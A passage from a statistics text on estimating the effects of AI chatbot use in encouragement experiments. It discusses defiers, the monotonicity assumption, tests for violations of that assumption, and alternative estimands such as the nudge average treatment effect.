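*Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (Picchetti, 2026) also allows for imperfect randomisation, and finds that the conclusion about mothers' employment holds only if violations of monotonicity and independence are very small. In an AI study with a proper lottery, randomisation is a concern only if attrition differs between the groups.

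### Less extreme assumptions about defiers

The table shows how much the range for the pension example depends on the assumed defier effect. It stops at 10% defiers because only 10% of unencouraged members use the chatbot. All figures are complier effects in percentage points and do not account for sampling error.

| Share of defiers | Defier effect could be anything | Defier effect is not negative | Defier effect is no larger than the complier effect, in either direction |
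|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9 to 27 | 18 to 27 | 17 to 20 |
| 2% | 0 to 33 | 17 to 33 | 14 to 20 |
| 5% | −20 to 47 | 13 to 47 | 10 to 20 |
| 10% | −40 to 60 | 10 to 60 | 7 to 20 |

If the defier effect isn't negative, the advice persuades at least as many defiers as it drives to do the opposite. This assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that people choose to consult, since someone who expected to resent the advice would probably not ask for it. A positive ITT then implies a positive complier effect, because defiers cannot have raised the ITT.

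The same assumption does not help when the ITT is negative. In the example of the older members who took the message for a sales pitch, the defier effect was positive and the estimate still had the wrong sign. A researcher who finds that encouraging people to use a chatbot that seems helpful made their decisions worse should consider whether the message discouraged the people the chatbot would have helped most from using it.

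The last column works for results in either direction. Zhu shows that the sign of the complier effect can be recovered if that effect is at least as large in magnitude as the defier effect. When compliers are also more numerous, defiers can't outweigh them. The size of the complier effect is then at most the Wald ratio and at least the ITT divided by the sum of the first stage and twice the share of defiers.

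Whether this assumption is believable depends on who the defiers are. It is plausible for Daniel, who reads up on pensions on his own and may gain little from the chatbot, but it would be wrong for the older members, whose average gain was four times the compliers'. A provider that was confident its defiers were like Daniel, but did not know how many there were, could report that using the chatbot makes compliers between 7 and 20 percentage points more likely to choose a low-fee fund.

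## When encouragement might make people use the AI less

The number of defiers depends largely on how a study encourages people. Some designs make defiers impossible, while others give people an obvious reason to avoid an assistant they would otherwise have used.

### Designs that rule defiers out

A design rules defiers out if nobody can use the AI without encouragement, or if everybody uses it with encouragement.

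The usual way to rule out defiers is to keep the comparison group from using the assistant, as the Alibaba trial and the Sichuan hospital experiment did. A patient who ignored the hospital's link because it offended him was a never-taker, since he could not have opened the chatbot without it. It does little harm if a few patients forward their links to friends in the comparison group, because a defier would then have to be someone who uses a friend's link but would ignore their own.

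The other way is to show the advice to everyone in the encouraged group. Suppose the pension provider's website automatically displays the chatbot's recommendation to the encouraged half, and the study counts members as users if the recommendation appeared on their screen. Every encouraged member is then a user, so nobody can be a defier, even if the other half can open the chatbot themselves. But many of these users won't read the recommendation.

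### Giving up one's own chatbot

Denying the comparison group access to the study's assistant rules out defiers only if "use" means using that assistant. If it means using any AI, the encouragement can still create defiers by leading some people to give up a chatbot they already use.

Most people who switch assistants are always-takers rather than defiers, because they use an AI with or without the message. But someone who drops one assistant and never gets advice from the other is a defier. Suppose the provider opens its chatbot only to members who get the message. Helen was going to ask ChatGPT about her pension that evening. Because of the message, she waits for the official chatbot instead, but it requires a password she has lost, so she chooses a fund without any advice.

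People like Helen can lower the estimate. In the earlier example of switching, the message brought the provider's chatbot 200 extra users per 1,000 members, but only 80 of them got AI advice because of the message, which produced 16 extra low-fee choices. If the 1,000 members also included 20 people like Helen, 10 of whom would choose a low-fee fund if they asked ChatGPT but not otherwise, the message would produce only 6 extra low-fee choices.

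| Meaning of use | Extra users per 1,000 | Estimated effect | True effect on compliers | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 80 − 20 = 60 | 10 points | 20 points | The Helens are defiers |
| The provider's chatbot | 200 | 3 points | 8 points | The message changes the Helens' decisions without their using the chatbot |

The narrower definition removes the defiers but doesn't solve the problem, which returns as a failure of the exclusion restriction.

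In many workplace trials, encouragement could have this effect. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Workers in both halves could also use other tools, such as ChatGPT. The design can rule out defiers for Copilot but not for AI in general, although easier access probably increased AI use for most people.

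There is little direct evidence on how often people give up their own assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed some students to use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. This raised reported use of ChatGPT by 60.2 percentage points. It also raised reported use of other AI models by 2.9 points, though that increase could be due to chance. Use of other models could hardly have fallen, because students in the comparison group used almost no AI. The Chilean course is a better test, since nearly all its students already used a general AI tool and the emails didn't change that. This suggests that few students gave up AI altogether, though a few could have stopped while others started.

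Besides asking both groups about AI use outside the study, researchers can make the study's assistant easy to open. Inviting people with "you can also ask our chatbot" gives them less reason to stop using their own chatbot than "ask our chatbot instead" does.

### "Just why are there no defiers?"

When both groups can open the assistant, ruling out defiers requires an argument about how people behave. Experts have long disagreed about how easy it is to find one. In 1989 the epidemiologist James Robins assumed monotonicity, meaning no defiers, in a trial of the AIDS drug AZT and called the assumption "often, but not always, reasonable". The statistician David Freedman was more sceptical in 2006, asking "just why are there no defiers?"

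Imbens replied in 2014 that an encouragement usually acts as an incentive. It makes the treatment more attractive or the alternative less attractive, so only someone who responded perversely would take the treatment less because of it. In one of his examples, researchers sent doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu, and 31% of patients were vaccinated with the letter and 19% without. Monotonicity there means that no patient missed a vaccination because the doctor got the letter. In another example, a programme to help people stop smoking, it means that nobody smoked more because they were assigned to the programme. Imbens thinks major violations are unlikely in such cases.

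He is more doubtful when the treatment depends on an official's judgement, as in the earlier example of judges. In *Rejoinder* (Imbens, 2014), he accepts that the same problem arises when researchers compare patients whose doctors have different preferences, and says it is important to distinguish these cases from those involving incentives.

The assumption that there are no defiers can be doubtful in an AI study even if nobody resents being encouraged. Suppose a bank randomly assigns each caller to one of two members of staff. One recommends the chatbot to most callers under 50, and the other recommends it only to a few callers over 60. The first recommends it more often overall, but a 65-year-old assigned to the first may miss a recommendation that the second would have made. Comparing two messages has the same weakness. A message about fees may attract more users than one about ethical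 investment, but some members will respond only to the second.

Others doubt monotonicity more generally. De Chaisemartin (2017), in *Tolerating defiance?*, calls it "often implausible" for instrumental variables, and *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* lists AI deployment, religion and politics as areas where defiers may be especially common.

The disagreement depends on whether an encouragement is an incentive for everyone. Imbens uses "incentive" broadly enough to include information, provided that it makes each individual more likely to take part. A £20 payment plausibly does this, but Freedman was asking whether a message does, since information can also put people off.

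Imbens adds that defiers have little effect on the estimate if they are few compared with compliers. This is more reassuring for a payment that raises AI use by 50 percentage points than for an email that raises it by 5.

### Resentment, suspicion and warnings

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist when people feel their freedom to choose is being threatened. A member who meant to ask the chatbot might refuse once the provider tells her she should. But someone can dislike a message without defying it. In the model in *Toggling the Defiers*, a person uses the treatment if their inclination to do so, plus or minus the message's influence, reaches a threshold.

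Suppose members use the chatbot if their interest in it is at least 50 out of 100, and an irritating message lowers that interest by 10. Someone at 80 drops to 70 and still uses it, while someone at 30 drops to 20 but wouldn't have used it anyway. Only people between 50 and 60 become defiers, even though everyone disliked the message equally. A survey that finds widespread irritation therefore doesn't show how many defiers there are.

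Most of the evidence on reactance to chatbots consists of such surveys. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine plans such as eating a burger or watering plants with a hosepipe. A chatbot then told them bluntly that they should do something else, suggested it politely, or let its disapproval slip out and corrected itself. The blunt version produced more reactance and weaker intentions to change than the polite one. The study measured feelings and intentions about imaginary choices, not behaviour. Participants were also reacting to the chatbot's advice, which is closer to backlash than to defiance, and they could not avoid the chatbot.

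Harari and Amir's experiments on unrequested AI help come closer to showing defiance. Participants who felt threatened also said they were less likely to use AI in future, but these too were stated intentions. In their donation experiment, Maier and colleagues asked three questions about reactance and also recorded a real decision about money. But people answered the questions after talking to the adviser, so their answers can't show whether an invitation would have kept anyone away.

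People may also avoid the AI because they distrust whoever sends the message, as Daniel does. An employee may instead worry that showing how much AI can do will put their own job at risk. Someone who quietly used an assistant might stop when their employer starts promoting it and counting who uses it.

An invitation can also make AI use feel more visible. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment where participants received AI recommendations for a task before a video call. In the treatment group, 42 people felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the control group, and only 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the recommendations, compared with 55. These are self-reports about how people used recommendations they already had, but they still give some reason to promise members that nobody will check whether they asked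 the chatbot.

A warning can create defiers who are neither resentful nor suspicious. Suppose a member assumes that the provider's chatbot is always right and plans to use it. If the message tells her that it sometimes makes mistakes and she sensibly rings an adviser instead, she is a defier. The experiments on warnings by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Orchinik and Rand can't show how common this is, because they concern how far a chatbot persuades people who talk to it, not whether people choose to open one. This possibility is another reason to put any warning inside the chatbot.

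A researcher can also soften the wording of the encouragement. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found a request less threatening, and complied more often, when it ended by saying they were free to refuse. An invitation to use a chatbot could end with the same statement.

### Does pressure reduce actual use?

In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54% of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't show defiance. Workers may avoid a tool because it is slow or unsuited to the task, and many of them would presumably have avoided it even if nobody had promoted it, which would make them never-takers. Measuring defiance requires a comparison with people who got no encouragement.

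In an experiment described by CUHK Business School, researchers divided 171 sales employees into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an AI tool, one could not use it, and one was free to choose. Those who had to use it were more likely to keep using it after the experiment ended. The requirement therefore doesn't seem to have put people off on average, although it could have put off a minority without changing the overall result.

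Stronger pressure can make people ask an AI more questions but use it less seriously. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that introduced an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and fines for repeated ones. Another 31.2% used it for the first time in April.

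Much of the new use was for show. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work, and activity surged towards the end of each month. The target was introduced without a comparison group, so these figures don't show how much of this behaviour it caused.

The evidence is better on the effect of halving the target. The company's branches made the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut monthly queries by about 29 per employee, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall, while queries most relevant to work increased. Among employees whose use had not clustered around 200, total use hardly changed,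 but serious queries replaced some of the trivial ones.

The heavier target therefore seems to have reduced some employees' serious use. Some employees could well be defiers if a researcher treated the 200-query target as the encouragement and the 100-query target as the comparison, and defined use as asking several work-related questions a month. These employees would be too busy filling a quota to use the assistant properly. If use were defined as submitting any query, the same people would probably be always-takers. The evidence is still indirect, because the company didn't assign the branches' timing at random.

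The problem in that study could also arise with payments, because people paid by a count have the same reason to inflate it. Paying people once for opening the chatbot is safer than paying them per question. Payments for other things can also change how people use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants wrote stories with AI help under different incentives, and one incentive led them to adopt fewer of the AI's suggestions. Many of those who adopted little had still made genuine attempts to use the AI, so they would count as users if use meant seeing its suggestions. But a bonus for independent thinking, offered only to the encouraged half, might discourage some people from consulting the AI at all.

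None of these studies found that encouragement lowered overall use of an AI tool. The encouragements in the coding course, the hospital and the Chilean course all raised average use of the assistant they promoted. But average use can rise even if encouragement makes some people use the assistant less, so these results are only weak evidence against defiers.

### Telling one half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to

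Some studies encourage one group to use AI and discourage the other. An early example is Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *No Great Equalizer* (2023). In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 UK adults with ChatGPT accounts, which only about one in six people surveyed by YouGov had. They encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT for three writing and reading tasks and told the other 537 not to. To make people follow the instructions, they emphasised extra rewards in the first group and threatened to exclude rule-breakers in the second.

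After each task, participants reported whether they had used AI.

| Task | Used AI when encouraged | Used AI when told not to | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving an email | 74% | 8% | 67 points |
| Assessing two arguments | 72% | 6% | 67 points |
| Answering questions about a text | 69% | 6% | 63 points |

Although 26–31% of the encouraged group didn't use ChatGPT, defiers can make up at most 6–8% of participants, because they must also be people who would use it when told not to. This limit varies with age: for the email task, 12% of participants aged 35 or under used AI against instructions, compared with 3% of those over 50. Encouragement raised reported use in every age group, by about 70 percentage points among people up to 50 and by 50 points among older people.

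These limits depend on people reporting their AI use honestly, and those threatened with exclusion had a reason to lie. Haslberger and colleagues ran samples of the task answers through software that detects AI-written text. For the questions about a text, the average score was 31 out of 100 in the encouraged group and 2 in the group banned from using AI. People who said they had obeyed the ban also did about as well as encouraged people who said they had not used AI. If many people in the banned group had lied about obeying, that group should have done better.

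The figures may overstate how many people broke the rule. On the email task, the 41 who admitted using AI scored about 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the rest of their group. Haslberger and colleagues suspect that many of the 41 were inattentive and clicked answers at random. Random answers can cause people to be wrongly counted as defiers, which is another reason to prefer server logs to questionnaires.

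The large first stage also limits how much defiers could bias the estimate. For the questions about a text, the encouraged group scored 1.35 points higher. Dividing this by the first stage of 0.63 gives a Wald ratio of about 2.1 points. Even if everyone who reported using AI against instructions was a defier, and AI's average effect on defiers differed from its average effect on compliers by one point, the estimate would be wrong by only about 0.09 points.

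The design doesn't show how people respond to an ordinary invitation. Haslberger and colleagues had tested a third group to whom they didn't mention AI, but dropped it from the final study because its answers were generally worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway. Without that group, nobody can tell how much of the 63–67 points came from the encouragement and how much from the ban, or distinguish people who are put off by encouragement from people who are tempted by a ban. A study meant to guide a real invitation should keep the neutral group, even though the first stage will be smaller.

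### Comparing the designs

Payments, defaults and reminders usually create fewer defiers than attempts to persuade. A payment gives nearly everyone a reason to use the chatbot, though a few people may wonder why the provider has to pay them. A default, such as a chat window that is already open, mainly saves effort. It is most likely to put off people who would have looked for the chatbot themselves but close anything that pops up. People have less reason to object to a plain reminder than to a sales pitch, but it can arrive at a bad moment. Someone who would have found the chatbot while choosing a fund may dismiss an earlier reminder, feel that they have already dealt with it, and not use the chatbot later.

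The verdicts in the table assume that the researcher has defined use as seeing the AI's answer, unless the row says otherwise.

| Design | Who might defy | Is monotonicity believable? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the encouraged group can open the assistant, and use means that assistant | Nobody | Yes, by construction |
| The same design, but use means any AI | People who give up their own chatbot and then don't use the study's | Only if few people abandon their own chatbot; ask both groups about outside use |
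| The answer appears automatically for everyone encouraged | Nobody | Yes, by construction, though many "users" may not read it |
| One payment for using the assistant | People who take the payment as a bad sign | Usually |
| Payment or penalty tied to a number of questions | People whose quota-filling displaces serious questions | Doubtful if use means serious use |
| Chat window open by default | People who close unrequested help but would have looked for it themselves | Usually |
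| Plain reminder | People who distrust the sender, or dismiss the reminder and forget | Often, but a few defiers matter because the first stage is small |
| Persuasive message, or one containing a warning | People who resent pressure, suspect a sales pitch or heed the warning | Doubtful, especially if the sender has something to gain |
| One group told to use AI, the other told not to | People who do the opposite of what they are told | Usually, and a large first stage limits the damage |
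| Two different messages, or staff who recommend AI to different people | People who respond only to the less effective message or adviser | No, without a further argument |

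## Testing the data for defiers

Researchers often have reason to suspect defiers. Christy and Kowalski (2026), in *Counting Defiers*, used language models to read 2,080 papers linked to randomised trials, and over 60% of the papers described some way in which defiers could arise. When a study promotes a chatbot that anyone can open, the design doesn't rule out defiers, so the next step is to check the results for evidence of them.

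A positive first stage doesn't show that there are no defiers, because it gives only the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. The data can't separate the two shares. If one always-taker, Tom, and one never-taker, Ruth, were replaced with one complier and one defier, the rate of use would stay the same, because each pair contains one user and one non-user with or without the message. The decisions would also stay the same if the complier and the defier would both choose as Tom does when they use the advice and as Ruth does when they don't. In any study with both always-takers and never-takers, the data therefore can't rule out defiers, although they can sometimes show that defiers exist.

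### Comparing people who made the same decision

The main test looks at use and decisions together. Consider members who used the chatbot and chose a low-fee fund. In the encouraged half, they are always-takers and compliers. In the other half, they are always-takers and defiers. Under random assignment and the exclusion restriction, the always-takers cancel out when the researcher compares the halves. With c and f again standing for the shares of compliers and defiers:

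(encouraged members who used the chatbot and chose a low-fee fund) − (unencouraged members who did so) = c × (share of compliers who choose it with the advice) − f × (share of defiers who choose it with the advice)

Without defiers, the last term is zero and the difference can't be negative. The same reasoning applies to non-users with the halves reversed, because compliers are non-users when they don't get the message. It also applies to any other decision, so the assumptions imply two rules:

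- For every possible decision, users who made it must be at least as common in the encouraged half as in the other half.
- For every possible decision, non-users who made it must be at least as common in the unencouraged half.

"Common" here means common as a share of everyone in that half. Comparing shares of users would be a mistake, because the message changes who the users are.

Słoczyński and colleagues trace these rules to a 1997 paper by Balke and Pearl. Kitagawa (2015) developed a statistical test of them in *A Test for Instrument Validity*. Kitagawa proves in the supplement that whenever the data obey both rules, a population that satisfies all the assumptions could have produced those data. So no other test of the same data could find a violation that these rules miss.

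Mourifié and Wan, in *Testing local average treatment effect assumptions*, restated the rules so that standard software can check them separately for people with each outcome. If the groups that did and did not receive the message are the same size, at least half of the users who made any given decision must have received the message, and at least half of the non-users who made that decision must not have received it.

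*Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints* (Huber and Mellace, 2015) compares averages for outcomes with many possible values, such as the fees a member pays. If there are no defiers, all the users in the unencouraged half are always-takers. When use is 30% without the message and 40% with it, always-takers make up three quarters of the encouraged users. The always-takers' average fee must then lie between the average for the three quarters of encouraged users who pay the least and the average for the three quarters who pay the most. If the unencouraged users' average falls outside that range, at least one assumption is wrong. The range is narrower when there are fewer compliers, so this check can catch more problems when the message has a small effect on use.

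### When the test finds defiers and when it misses them

Suppose that each half of the provider's members has 1,000 people, made up of 150 compliers (15%), 50 defiers (5%), 250 always-takers (25%) and 550 never-takers (55%). All 50 defiers and 100 of the always-takers would choose a low-fee fund after using the chatbot. The table shows how many users made each decision, first if no compliers would choose a low-fee fund after using the chatbot and then if half of them would.

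| | With the message | Without the message | Does the rule for users hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No compliers choose a low-fee fund** | | | |
| Users who chose a low-fee fund | 100 | 150 | No |
| Users who chose another fund | 300 | 150 | Yes |
| **Half the compliers choose a low-fee fund** | | | |
| Users who chose a low-fee fund | 175 | 150 | Yes |
| Users who chose another fund | 225 | 150 | Yes |

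If no compliers choose a low-fee fund, the message removes 50 defiers from the low-fee users and adds nobody, so the test detects the defiers. If half the compliers choose one, the message also adds 75 compliers, which more than makes up for the 50 missing defiers, so the rule for users no longer detects them.

Data on the non-users may not reveal the defiers either. Suppose that, without the chatbot, 45 of the compliers, 10 of the defiers and 165 of the never-takers would choose a low-fee fund. Then 175 non-users choose a low-fee fund with the message and 210 without it, while 425 choose another fund with the message and 490 without it. Both counts are lower with the message, so they satisfy the rule even though there are defiers.

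The estimate can still be badly wrong when the data pass the test. If half the compliers choose a low-fee fund after using the chatbot, 350 encouraged members and 360 unencouraged members choose one overall. Encouragement therefore lowers low-fee choices by 1 percentage point. Dividing this effect by the first stage of 10 points gives a Wald ratio of −10 points, even though the chatbot raises low-fee choices from 30% to 50% among compliers and from 20% to 100% among defiers.

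Recording decisions in more detail can help reveal defiers. Suppose that 65 of the 75 compliers who choose a low-fee fund pick the share fund and the other 10 pick the bond fund, while 40 of the 50 defiers pick the bond fund. If always-takers are unchanged, the encouraged half will have 30 fewer users with the bond fund, which breaks the rule. However, the more categories a researcher checks, the more likely one is to appear to break the rule by chance.

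Violations can also go undetected in small samples. With 1,000 members in each half, the fall from 150 to 100 low-fee users is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 200 in each half, the equivalent fall from 30 to 20 could easily be due to chance.

A yes-or-no decision gives four comparisons, two for users and two for non-users. Comey and colleagues describe a simple way to test several such comparisons together, by making one copy of the data for each, running a single regression on all the copies, and checking whether the smallest difference is further below zero than chance would explain. Their version also tests whether use ever makes the outcome worse. A researcher interested only in defiers should leave that condition out, because the complier effect doesn't require it.

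Słoczyński and colleagues warn that passing the test is especially uninformative when the first stage is strong, because compliers can then outnumber defiers at every outcome. Messages about chatbots usually have a weaker first stage, which makes defiers easier to detect.

### What a failed test means

A failed test shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Suppose there are 300 always-takers, 100 compliers and no defiers in each half. Without the message, 150 of the always-takers choose a low-fee fund. With the message, only 90 do, because it includes a warning about AI errors that makes them trust the advice less. If 25 compliers also choose a low-fee fund, 115 advice users choose one with the message, compared with 150 without it. The test fails because the message violates the exclusion restriction, even though there are no defiers. Defiers, faulty randomisation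 or uneven dropout from the two halves could produce the same pattern.

If the comparison group can't open the chatbot, there are no defiers, and only the rule for non-users is left to check. Huber and Mellace point out that a violation then suggests a direct effect of the encouragement. Passing doesn't rule out such an effect, however. The coding course narrowly passes, although the exclusion restriction is doubtful there.

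Słoczyński and colleagues applied tests of this kind to three existing studies and clearly rejected the assumptions in one. They say researchers still use the tests too rarely. The tests need only data that an encouragement study already collects, so there is little reason to leave them out.

### Looking for groups that use the AI less

Within any group of members, the first stage is again the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. If it is negative, the group must contain defiers. In the earlier example, where the message put off older members, use rose by 20 percentage points among younger members and fell by 10 points among older ones. Older members made up half the sample, so at least 5% of all members were defiers.

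This check separates defiers from other problems better than the test of decisions does. It uses only the records of who used the chatbot, so a direct effect of the message on fund choices can't cause a false alarm. But a positive first stage in every group doesn't rule out defiers, because compliers may outnumber them in each one.

Researchers should define the groups by characteristics recorded before the message goes out. If the provider asks members afterwards whether they trust it, the message itself may have made some of them distrustful. The distrustful members in the two halves would then be different kinds of people, and a difference in their use wouldn't necessarily be an effect of the message.

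Researchers should also choose the groups before seeing the results. If a message has no effect on use in any of 20 separate groups, and a researcher tests each for a fall at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant fall. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, which means testing each of the 20 at 0.25%. This correction makes real defiers harder to detect, so it is better to choose a few groups where there is good reason to expect defiance.

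The most useful groups to test are those that can contain few compliers. Suppose the provider identifies members who consulted the chatbot before each of their last few pension decisions, and 90% of them use it again without a message. At most 10% can be compliers, so they can't conceal many defiers. In a group where only 10% use the chatbot without a message, at most 10% could be defiers, and up to 90% could be compliers, which is enough to conceal all the defiers.

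Software can search for groups that the researcher hadn't thought to test. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* describes a machine-learning method that looks for groups in which the data break the rules about use and decisions. Słoczyński and colleagues also recommend the package montest, which can choose groups for the first-stage check. To avoid mistaking noise for defiance, a researcher can search in one part of the data and test the resulting groups in another.

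With a further assumption, differences between groups can reveal defiers even when no group has a negative first stage. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (Shahn and Madigan, 2025) shows how to estimate the joint distribution of people's two potential outcomes from one study, using a characteristic recorded beforehand. The same reasoning can be applied to chatbot use. Among members with experience of AI, the rate of chatbot use is 50% both with and without the message. Among the others, it is 10% without the message and 26% with it.

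The share of defiers can be calculated by assuming that experience doesn't affect how likely members are to use the chatbot with the message, once we know whether they would use it without the message. This leaves two unknown probabilities, one for members who would use the chatbot without the message and one for those who wouldn't. The two observed rates of use then give only one solution, in which the message keeps 80% of those who would have used the chatbot anyway and brings in 20% of those who wouldn't have. This implies that 10% of experienced members and 2% of the others are defiers.

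The result depends heavily on the assumption. Experienced members may be less easily put off because they know what they want from a chatbot, or more easily put off because they dislike being told about a tool they already use. The data from these two groups can't show which is true, because two probabilities can be chosen to fit any two rates of use, as long as both probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

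### Counting defiers from the lottery itself

Christy and Kowalski argue that the lottery itself provides some evidence about defiers. Their method needs only the number of people in each half who took up the treatment and the number who didn't. It treats the participants and their types as fixed and counts how many of the possible lottery draws would have produced the observed numbers.

In their example, a doctor offers three of six smokers a payment to quit. Quitting corresponds to using the AI. Two of the three with the offer quit, and one of the three without it did. There are 20 ways to choose which three get the offer, and three possible samples have the same overall quit rates as the data.

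| Who the six patients might be | Draws out of 20 that match the data |
|---|---|
| 2 always-takers, 2 compliers, 2 never-takers | 8 |
| 1 always-taker, 3 compliers, 1 defier, 1 never-taker | 6 |
| 4 compliers, 2 defiers | 12 |

The sample in the last row matches the data if the offer goes to two of the four compliers, which can happen in six ways, and one of the two defiers, which can happen in two ways, so 6 × 2 = 12 draws match. The sample without defiers matches if one patient of each type gets the offer, which can happen in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The method therefore estimates four compliers and two defiers. In general, a sample tends to match the data in more ways when it contains fewer types and each type is split evenly between the halves.

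Christy and Kowalski applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, researchers offered payments to 306 of 612 pregnant smokers. Of the women offered payments, 69 quit, compared with 26 of the other 306. The best estimate was no defiers, but the 95% credible range ran from 0 to 12% of the women. This range combines the data with an initial assumption that all possible samples are equally likely. In the second experiment, 115 people answered a hypothetical question about becoming organ donors. Among those who would be donors unless they opted out, 50 of 61 agreed to donate, compared with 23 of the 54 who had to opt in. The best estimate was 21 defiers, or 18% of the sample, with a credible range from 0 to 30%.

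This evidence is very weak. In the organ-donor experiment, about 3.4% of possible draws would produce the data if there were 21 defiers, compared with about 3.1% if there were none. The estimate can also change abruptly. Christy and Kowalski calculate that if 36% of the smokers without the offer had quit instead of 8%, and the effect of the offer had still been 14 percentage points, the estimated share of defiers would have jumped from zero to 36%. This could happen without any change in the women's reasons for defying the offer.

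The evidence also concerns only the people in the study. If they are a random sample from a large population, the data contain no information about how many defiers that population has beyond what the rates of use already imply. Christy and Kowalski accept this and don't call their method a test of monotonicity. They argue that weak evidence is better than none for someone who cares about the particular people in the study, such as a doctor with six patients. The evidence is much less useful to a pension provider deciding whether to message its future members.

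An earlier paper also called *Counting Defiers* (Kowalski, 2019) applied a related method to the family-size study, where the first stage is about 6 percentage points. It estimated about 25% compliers and 19% defiers, a defier share far above the 5% that de Chaisemartin considered a cautious upper limit. Kowalski later replaced that paper.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) questions how much anyone can learn this way. In theory, the data can reveal how many defiers a fixed group contains, but this assumes that the lottery is run repeatedly on the same people, whereas a real study runs it once. Critics have also shown that some initial beliefs about monotonicity would never change, whatever the data. Christy and Kowalski reply that such beliefs are very unusual, because anyone who held them would have to consider many possible samples impossible. Even if Christy and Kowalski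 are right, the data would usually give someone with more ordinary beliefs little reason to change them much.

### Encouraging the same person many times

If people can use an AI assistant every day, researchers can randomise the encouragement repeatedly. An employer could decide at random each morning whether to remind each worker about the assistant, then compare that worker's use on days with and without a reminder. A worker who uses it on 12 of 20 days without a reminder but only 2 of 20 days with one is probably reacting against the reminders.

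Chance produces many apparent defiers when each person is observed for only a few days. Suppose the reminders affect nobody, and each of 1,000 workers has a 50% chance of using the assistant on any day. Over five days with a reminder and five without, about 55 workers will use it at least three fewer times on the reminder days. The employer can test whether such people are real defiers by identifying them in the first month and continuing to randomise the reminders in the second. If their use is still lower on reminder days, the reminders are reducing it. This is the subgroup check applied to a group defined by past behaviour.

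Dawid and Musio (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. They argue that it is usually more reasonable to think of a person's potential responses as varying from one occasion to the next. Daniel might defy a message on Monday, when he has just read about hidden pension charges, and be an always-taker on Thursday. The group of compliers would then change too, so they call the practical relevance of the complier effect "debatable". They regard monotonicity as generally untestable because nobody can observe both responses on a single occasion. They make an exception for trials in which people can't get the treatment unless the researchers offer it.

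If Dawid is right, repeated randomisation shows how the message changes a person's average chance of using the assistant, but not what it did on a particular day. A worker who uses the assistant on 30% of days without the message and 40% of days with it may never defy the message, or may comply on 25% of days and defy on 15%.

As with separate groups of compliers and defiers, this doesn't bias the estimate if the advice has the same average effect on both kinds of day. The estimate is biased if reminders put him off mainly when he is busy with a difficult task and advice would help him most on those days.

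Repetition can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. The tenth reminder may annoy someone who welcomed the first, and a worker who learns something from the assistant on Monday may not need it on Tuesday. Longer gaps between reminders reduce these problems but make the study slower. The method suits customer service or programming better than choosing a pension fund, which few people do more than a few times in their lives.

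### Asking people what they would do

A survey can ask people both "Would you use the chatbot if we sent you this message?" and "Would you use it if we didn't?" Anyone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second is a defier by their own account. But people may not know how they would react, and seeing the two questions together may make them reluctant to admit that a message would put them off.

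Hypothetical answers can misrepresent even the average effect of an encouragement. In the organ-donor experiment, changing the default raised the share of people who said they would donate from 43% to 82%. Christy and Kowalski contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Kessler and Roth, in which people made real decisions about registering as donors and the average effect was close to zero.

The answers are more useful for choosing a group to study. The provider could ask the questions some weeks before the lottery, then send the message to a random half of the members who say it would put them off. If the message reduces actual use in this group, at least some of them are defiers. If it increases use, their answers were a poor guide to their behaviour, though a few of them could still be defiers. The questions may draw attention to the chatbot or arouse suspicion, so a provider with enough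 members could ask only a random subset and check whether the message has a similar effect on everyone else.

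## Estimating an effect when defiers cannot be ruled out

Researchers who can't rule out defiers can still estimate an effect of AI advice, but they may have to change the group it describes, make a different assumption about defiers, add a second encouragement, or report a range instead of a single estimate. All four approaches require random assignment and the exclusion restriction.

### The nudge average treatment effect

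Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *The Nudge Average Treatment Effect*, proposes averaging over everyone whose use the encouragement changes in either direction. This nudge-able group consists of the compliers and the defiers. The average effect of use within it is the nudge average treatment effect (NATE):

NATE = (c × complier effect + f × defier effect) ÷ (c + f)

As before, c and f are the shares of compliers and defiers. Defiers have positive weight in the NATE but negative weight in the Wald ratio. Suppose 15% of the pension provider's members are compliers and 5% are defiers. The effects below are in percentage points.

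| Complier effect | Defier effect | NATE | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| +10 | −10 | 5 | 20 |

If the advice moves compliers and defiers equally, all the figures are the same. If it moves defiers away from the advised option, the Wald ratio is twice the complier effect and four times the NATE.

The NATE makes most sense when neither version of the encouragement is clearly stronger. Tchetgen Tchetgen's example is a social programme in which each applicant is randomly assigned to one of two officials for screening. The NATE is then the programme's effect on applicants whom only one official would admit. The example of the two bank employees who recommend a chatbot to different kinds of caller is similar.

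The Wald ratio equals the NATE under four conditions:

- Random assignment and the exclusion restriction hold.
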